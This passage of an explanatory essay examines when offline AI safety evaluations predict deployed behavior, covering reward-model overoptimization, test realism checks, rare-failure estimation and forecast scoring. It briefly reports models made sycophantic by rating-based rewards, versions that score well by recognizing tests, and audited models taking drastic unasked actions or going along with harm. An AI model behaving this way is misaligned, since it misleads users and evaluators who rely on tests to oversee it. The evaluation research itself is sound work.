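The drug reduces the share of patients with frequent irregular beats from 50% to 10%. In both groups, patients with rare irregular beats are less likely to die. A researcher who applied the death rates from the untreated group would predict 48 deaths among patients on the drug (100 × 12% + 900 × 4%), down from 80 without it. The actual number is 108, because the drug also raises every patient's risk of death by 6 percentage points in some other way. The surrogate fails Prentice's fourth criterion, since patients with the same frequency of irregular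 beats have different death rates depending on whether they took the drug.

The ChatGPT update that flattered users may be a similar case. A thumbs-up usually means the reply was good, but adding such ratings to the training rewards probably contributed to the flattery.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions by Tyler VanderWeele for spotting a misleading surrogate. A developer could adapt them to a change in training:

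- Could the training make live behavior worse in a way that doesn't affect the score?
- Could the score and live behavior be correlated only because something else, such as general capability, improves both?
- Could the training improve behavior in some situations, while the live harm comes from others?

The last question would apply if the shop trained its agent to refuse blunt requests for a stranger's address. The offline score might improve greatly, but customers would be little safer if almost all leaks after deployment came from people who give a plausible reason for asking.

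### The highest of twenty scores

Choosing the system with the highest score makes that score misleading, even if the test is fair. Suppose the shop trains 20 versions of its agent, all equally good, and each would pass 90% of an unlimited supply of test questions. The shop asks each version 500 questions. By chance, the scores vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.34 percentage points

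If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore

90% + 1.87 × 1.34 ≈ 92.5%

The winner appears to fail 7.5% of questions, but it is no better than the others and would fail an average of 10% of fresh questions.

| Equally good versions | Winner's score overstated by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
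| 5 | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points |

Picking the winner is still sensible if the versions really differ, because the shop gets a better agent than it would by picking at random. If the versions' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner of 20 will score about 3.1 points above average, and its true pass rate will be about 1.1 points above average.

A longer test reduces this error by reducing noise, but it does not help if the scores differ for a reason unrelated to good conduct. If some versions score well because they recognize tests, a longer test only makes the shop more likely to choose the version that recognizes them best.

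### Training against an imperfect score

Training searches through far more possibilities than choosing among 20 finished versions does. Goodhart's law is a common warning in economics and AI that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Researchers have studied this effect most closely in reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers train a language model to earn high scores from it, so the reward model is both an offline metric and a training target.

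*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far such training can go wrong. It uses a fixed reward model in place of human raters, treats that model's scores as the truth, and trains language models to score well on imperfect copies of it. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its score from the fixed reward model first rose and then fell.

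*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for the gain in the true score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's answers differ from those it gave before training. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks where the slope, α − β log d − β, is zero:

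d* = e^(α/β − 1)

The gain returns to zero at e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the best stopping point, d*. A developer who moves the model that far loses the whole gain, even though the reward model's own score may rise throughout.

In the same paper, the formula also fit results from training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the true score. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so the evidence that the true score rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

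More human judgments allow a developer to optimize further, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model of the problem, the true gain can be at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1 and K is large, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises this ceiling by only 11%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a scaling law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. A large reward model again stood in for people, so the experiments cannot show what happens when the people themselves misjudge an answer.

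### Does an accurate reward model train a better language model?

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of benchmark questions on which it gives the best answer the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is. In the first use it tested, a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

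Accuracy was a much weaker guide when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model. The least accurate reward models led to worse results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark did about equally well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. The study measured skills such as math and following instructions, not harm or behavior after deployment.

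The difference between the two uses makes sense because picking from 16 answers leaves the language model unchanged, while training leads it to write new kinds of answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that these answers may differ substantially from the ones in a benchmark, so accuracy on the benchmark can mislead. The problem is again poor coverage, but here training itself creates the cases that the benchmark leaves out.

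In *R-Align* (2026), researchers took two reward models with similar accuracy on several benchmarks and used each to train a separate copy of the same language model. The training score rose steadily in both runs, but only one copy kept improving on independent tests, while the other's performance collapsed.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's "true" improvement, as measured by another reward model, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Excluding errors that were unlikely to affect training usually increased the correlation, but it remained below 0.4.

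Their theory helps explain why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide. Errors in scoring answers that the language model almost never writes have little effect, and some errors even help. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the language model starts out writing the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. With accurate scores, training makes the mediocre answer even more common and can stall there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the language model can move straight to the best one.

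A language model can learn slowly even from an accurate reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a reward model provides little training signal if it gives nearly the same score to everything the language model writes. Better benchmarks may narrow the gap between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it helps produce. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with that quality than other benchmarks achieve.

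A language model's training score can be just as unreliable. In *CircuitLens* (2026), which compared ways of choosing math problems for training, this score had a correlation of −0.18 with later test accuracy. The models with the lowest training scores did best on two of the later tests. But the models did not all train on the same problems, so their training scores were not directly comparable.

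### When gains carry over

A metric can stay valid even when it is optimized for. Lowering blood pressure has no effect that patients can feel, but trials have shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) reports that makers of new blood pressure drugs therefore had to prove only that the drugs lowered blood pressure.

Optimizing for a metric has worked in AI too. After OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly on a sycophancy score, the drop in sycophancy carried over to live use. Salaudeen and colleagues note that methods that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on new, real tasks. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained models to write research reports, the training score was higher for the worse of two starting models. Among runs from the same starting model, though, a higher training score usually meant better results on later tests.

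No developer can get a guarantee that covers every possible system. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is completely safe to optimize only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true goal. But a developer only needs the proxy to be right about the policies that training is likely to produce. This is more plausible if training stays close to the starting model, and if improving the behavior is easier than finding a way around the test. The shop could keep changing the stories that its simulated callers tell, so that checking a caller's identity becomes easier to learn than a list of suspicious phrases.

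A metric can also stop being a valid stand-in when nobody has optimized for it. Across 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease worsened predicted its effect on survival with an R² of 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that it fell because a growing number of effective drugs were available to patients after their disease worsened. Similarly, if the shop hired staff to approve every message containing an address, Ash and Cedar might leak equally rarely in live use, even though their offline scores differed as much as before.

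## How can evaluators detect that an offline metric no longer predicts deployment?

If the shop's staff began approving every message that contains an address, an evaluator could not tell from the offline test alone that it had stopped predicting live leaks. The evaluator would have to compare the test with outside evidence, such as real conversations or known live rates. Some of these comparisons are possible before a release, and others only during or after it.

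### Telling test transcripts from real ones

The first check needs a sample of real conversations but no live failure rates. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of test and real transcripts, labels each by its origin, and splits the mixture at random into two parts. The evaluator then trains a classifier on one part to predict the labels, measures its accuracy on the other, and compares that accuracy with chance. If test and real transcripts come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to chance.

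With m held-out transcripts, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√m). For 1,000 transcripts, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so guessing would score above 52.6% less than 5% of the time. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for statistical power implies that the check detects a difference 94% of the time with 1,000 held-out transcripts, but only 26% of the time with 100.

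High accuracy means that the test and real transcripts differ, but the difference may be harmless, such as a lack of typing errors in the test. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) treat detecting a shift and judging its harm as separate problems, and find that classifiers of this kind tend to help with both. To judge the harm, the evaluator can read the transcripts that the classifier most confidently labels real. For the shop, these might be conversations about collecting a relative's parcel.

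Even with a large sample, evaluators can miss a rare kind of conversation that the test lacks. If 1 in 1,000 real conversations is of such a kind and the rest match the test, the best possible classifier for telling real conversations from test ones is right 50.05% of the time. Evaluators would need about 2.7 million held-out transcripts for an even chance of noticing the difference.

For long agent transcripts, evaluators often ask a language model which of two transcripts is real. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to compare audits of themselves with real chats. The models judged the audit more realistic only 1% to 14% of the time. Subject matter may partly explain this result, because the real chats came from WildChat and the audits did not imitate its topics.

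The researchers then had the auditor draft several versions of each step, revise them using the tested model's criticism, and keep the most realistic one. The share of comparisons the audits won rose from 6% to 26%. Measured misbehavior rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Many of GPT-5.5's bad scores had come from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios with blatant wrongdoing and nobody to report it to, and the realistic audits had no such scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blatantly harmful requests, but it often went along with harm when the realistic audits placed it inside routine work. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and this check does not show which.

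A judge model also needs a baseline from real transcripts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) compared real coding sessions with other real sessions, and the judge picked the first set 43% of the time, not the 50% expected by chance. Audits that continued those sessions scored 42%, and audits written from scratch scored 29%. Without the baseline, 42% would have looked like a small failure of realism. But each continued audit included the real opening of its session, and differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in scores, so the judge may have been responding mostly to the real part. A stricter test is to give the judge one shared opening with two continuations, one real and one simulated, as OpenAI did for its simulated coding tools.

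### Checking the test against known live rates

The evaluator can next run the offline test on the model already in use, whose live rates are known. OpenAI did this in its same-model replays and traced most of the largest forecasting errors to the test environment. If Birch now answers the shop's customers, the shop would find 8 leaks in 100,000 test conversations and 80 in 100,000 live ones. The 95% interval for the ratio of live to test leaks is about 5 to 21, so the test understates leaks. If the shop had found 60 leaks in the test, the interval would have been 0.95 to 1.9, and the shop could not have told whether the test was wrong.

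A match for Birch does not guarantee a match for the next version, which may use tools that the test simulates badly. Scoring past releases is a broader check because it shows whether the test tracked changes between versions. The usual summary is a correlation, and with few releases it is very uncertain. The standard interval uses Fisher's transformation of the correlation r:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

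For n independent systems, the Fisher transform of the correlation, z = artanh(r), has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.91 and n = 8, the 95% confidence interval for z is 1.53 ± 0.88, which corresponds to correlations from 0.57 to 0.98.

| Systems compared | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.91 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.41 to 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| 60 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

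The correlation of 0.90 across eight driving systems is about as uncertain as the one in the second row. OpenAI's correlation of 0.91 came from 60 behavior-release pairs, covering the same 20 behaviors in each of three releases. If errors for the same behavior tend to be correlated across releases, the interval for a sample of 20 is more accurate than the one for 60.

Checking the test against past releases also gives an overoptimistic result if the developer adjusted the test to fit those releases. The shop could avoid this by using older versions to settle the test's design and keeping the latest one for a single final check.

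### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose a test of 100,000 conversations finds no leaks. The highest leak rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The true rate could be about 3 in 100,000, or 110 leaks a year at the shop's 10,000 conversations a day. If the grader catches only half of all leaks, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000.

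Two methods try to learn more from a small test by estimating the probability of a bad answer to each question instead of sampling one answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that the highest such probability, p, rises predictably with the number of questions. Each tenfold increase in questions multiplies −ln p by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 questions gets a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 gets one 1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, p will be 4.6% for 10,000 questions and 12.9% for 100,000.

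Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time. The average error on a log scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

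In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but only a proxy for harmful answers in general. The small and large sets of questions also came from the same source, so the accuracy figures do not cover cases where users' questions change.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a bad answer to a single question with fewer samples. They alter a model's activations to make an unsafe version that gives bad answers often. They sample from that version, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The inverse-propensity estimator uses the same correction. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to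 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to measure a probability near 1 in 10,000.

Asking each question only once can miss differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked once. After 10,000 tries per question, Llama had answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

Small changes in wording matter even more. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but a paraphrase raised it to 19%. An accurate estimate for one question is a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues did predict the worst case among unseen questions from a random sample of 30% of all the questions. But the questions were all paraphrases of 309 originals, so for nearly every unseen question, the sample included another version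 of it.

The method needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on small open models giving single replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that does not need the tested model's weights and applies it to 12 models, including two leading ones. The alternative measures excessive use of computing resources, and its probabilities apply to prompts drawn from an artificial distribution, so a developer would still have to show that real prompts resemble those.

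### Recording the forecast

Before release, the evaluator writes down what the test predicts. Suppose a new version of the shop's agent, Dogwood, leaks 4 times per 100,000 conversations offline. The earlier versions all leaked ten times as often in live use as they did offline, so the shop forecasts 40 leaks per 100,000 live conversations.

A forecast can be checked only if it specifies the behavior, grader, period, sample and scoring method. A vague one, such as "leaks will be rare", is compatible with almost any result. Williams and colleagues fixed all of these details for GPT-5.4, including a measurement period from 7 to 21 days after release, and deposited the plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The shop should also record a range, such as an 80% chance that the rate will fall between 20 and 80, and what it will do if the rate is above that range.

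Registering a forecast prevents the developer from choosing, after seeing the results, the grader or the week that makes the test look best, though it does not improve the forecast itself. If the developer improves the test after registering, it can file a second forecast before looking at live data and later report how both did. OpenAI made corrections after seeing the results, which shows why the original numbers need to stay on record.

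### Shadow running, staged rollout and A/B tests

In shadow running, the shop sends Dogwood a copy of each live request, but customers still receive Birch's replies, and Dogwood's tool calls have no effect. Because the requests are current, the test can reveal new kinds of question that older logs lack. It can also reveal technical faults, such as badly formed calls to the order database. But the test is still open-loop, because the conversation continues from Birch's reply. If Dogwood would have asked for proof of identity, the shop never learns how the customer would have responded.

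A staged rollout gives the new version to a small share of customers first, which limits the damage from common failures but is much less useful for rare ones. If Dogwood handles 1% of conversations, or 100 a day, and leaks at the forecast rate, the shop should expect one leak every 25 days. A month without leaks would be compatible with a rate of 100 per 100,000, which is worse than Birch's 80. The first customers should also be a random sample, because employees and volunteers may behave differently from the general public.

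An A/B test compares the new version with the old one over the same days, so a holiday rush or a news story affects both. Its main limitation for rare harms is the number of conversations it needs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 40 per 100,000 from Birch's 80, the shop needs about 59,000 conversations with each version, which takes 12 days if it splits its traffic evenly. Distinguishing Dogwood from Ash, at 30 per 100,000, would take about 550,000 conversations with each, or nearly four months.

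These figures hold only if the shop counts leaks correctly. If the live measure is flawed, as it was for the ChatGPT update that flattered users, an A/B test can confirm a forecast and still mislead the shop.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A robotics team cannot run tens of thousands of real trials, but it can use a small number to correct a simulator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For robots, the team pairs each real trial with a simulated one that has the same object and starting position. It also runs many extra simulations. The estimate is

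(average of the extra simulations) + (average of real minus simulated results in the pairs)

The second term, called the rectifier, measures the simulator's bias. Suppose 1,000 simulated trials succeed 80% of the time, and 50 paired trials succeed 78% of the time in simulation and 66% in reality. The corrected estimate is 80% + (66% − 78%) = 68%.

If the real trials are a random sample of the same situations as the simulations, this estimate is right on average even when the simulator is poor. Its precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. The estimate's variance is approximately

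Var(real − simulated) / n + Var(simulated) / N

for n pairs and N extra simulations. More simulations shrink only the second term. The table gives three ways the 50 pairs could have turned out, all with the same success rates of 78% and 66%. The 50 real trials on their own would have a margin of error of 13.1 points.

| Pairs with different results | Correlation within pairs | Margin of error after correction | Equivalent number of real trials |
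|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 9.3 points | 99 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 12.2 points | 58 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 17.4 points | 29 |

In the last row, the simulator has a realistic overall success rate but doesn't predict which trials will succeed, and using it is like discarding 21 real trials. The gain from using a simulator disappears once 12 of the 50 pairs disagree.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce this risk by multiplying the simulator's contribution by a number λ, which they estimate from the pairs. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulator. They write that the resulting intervals always improve on those from real data alone, but they prove this only for large samples. With few pairs, the estimate of λ is noisy. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that for normally distributed data and unlimited simulations, the method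 helps only if the correlation between simulated and real results exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for n = 50 pairs and 0.24 for n = 20. They also found that using the same pairs to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the original method to a real robot arm and called it SureSim. They photographed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each for the simulator. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.72. The interval for the policy's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16,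 so the same precision took over 25% fewer real trials.

For a second policy, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When the researchers dropped the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator's results distinguished the hardest position from the others but could not predict the smaller differences among the remaining three. A developer therefore has to check the correlation again whenever the mix of tasks changes, even with the same robot and simulator.

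SureSim's interval is valid for any number of trials if the real and simulated objects come from the same distribution. This was only approximately true in these experiments because the extra objects came from online collections. If those objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too high, and evaluators could not detect the error from the pairs.

The same method can correct an AI grader, using human labels in place of real trials. But it works poorly for rare failures. At 40 leaks per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 50 labeled conversations has about a 2% chance of containing at least one leak, so the correction would nearly always miss the leaks the grader overlooked.

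### Scoring the forecast after release

Evaluators can check whether a test added any information by comparing its forecast's error with the error from assuming the previous version's rate won't change. Suppose Dogwood turns out to leak 60 times per 100,000 conversations. The shop's forecast of 40 correctly predicted an improvement on Birch but was off by 1.5x, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 1.33x. OpenAI's simulation did not beat this no-change baseline on average.

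Directional accuracy alone can overstate how well a simulation predicts deployment. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's simulation predicted that replies breaking its self-harm rules would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000. The live rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0, but the prediction still counts as correct because the direction was right.

Evaluators can't judge an offline test from one behavior. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the old rates on 20 behaviors, using a sign-flip test. This test takes the difference between the two methods' errors for each behavior and reverses the signs in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the average difference favors the simulation at least as much as the actual average did. With four behaviors there are only 16 combinations, so the p-value can't fall below 1/16, or 0.0625, even if the simulation is more accurate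 on all four. A team that tracks only four behaviors would have to pool results from several releases to get a lower p-value.

Evaluators can also count how many live rates fall inside their registered ranges. If the shop gives 80% ranges for 20 unrelated behaviors, about 16 of the live rates should fall inside. If only 10 do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because accurate 80% ranges would contain 10 or fewer of the rates only about 0.3% of the time.

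This scoring covers only listed failures, so the evaluator also has to audit a sample of live conversations. A larger sample can rule out rarer failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that an audit needs at least 10 occurrences of a behavior to catch it. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior and a 5% overall chance of missing one, or 0.5% for each. A behavior expected 20 times in a sample has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times, so they set their threshold at the rate that would produce 20 expected cases in their sample, roughly 3 per 100,000. The shop, auditing 10,000 conversations to the same standard, could rule out only new failures that occur at least 200 times per 100,000, and would have to rely on complaints and incident reports for anything rarer.

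### When to repeat the checks

Passing these checks shows only that a metric worked for the users, tools and tasks tested. Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts hold only for conversations like the ones they sampled. They list new applications, outside tools, world events and seasonal changes as reasons later conversations may differ. Privacy rules can also change which conversations a developer is allowed to sample.

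When an agent gets new tools, the evaluator should replay old conversations using the current model with those tools and compare the results with early live use. If the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses, for example, the old conversations contain no real responses from that tool, and simulated ones may be wrong. The model can also use the tool to cause kinds of harm that aren't on the list of known failures.

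Evaluators need new closed-loop tests when agents take on longer tasks, because mistakes can compound over more steps and lead to situations that never arise in short tests.

If the shop opens in another country or starts serving businesses, it can repeat the classifier check on the new customers' conversations within days. It should also calculate failure rates for the new group separately, because the overall rate can hide a large difference. If new customers make up 5% of traffic and leak rates among them are five times as high, the overall rate rises by only 20%, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

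Evidence that a metric predicts deployment may not hold after developers train the agent on that metric, because the evidence came from versions that had not learned to satisfy it. Replaying the old model cannot reveal this problem, so the evaluator needs a second test that was not used to train the agent or to choose between versions. If Dogwood's score improves on the questions it trained on but not on new ones written to measure the same behavior, the shop should stop using the first score to forecast leaks.
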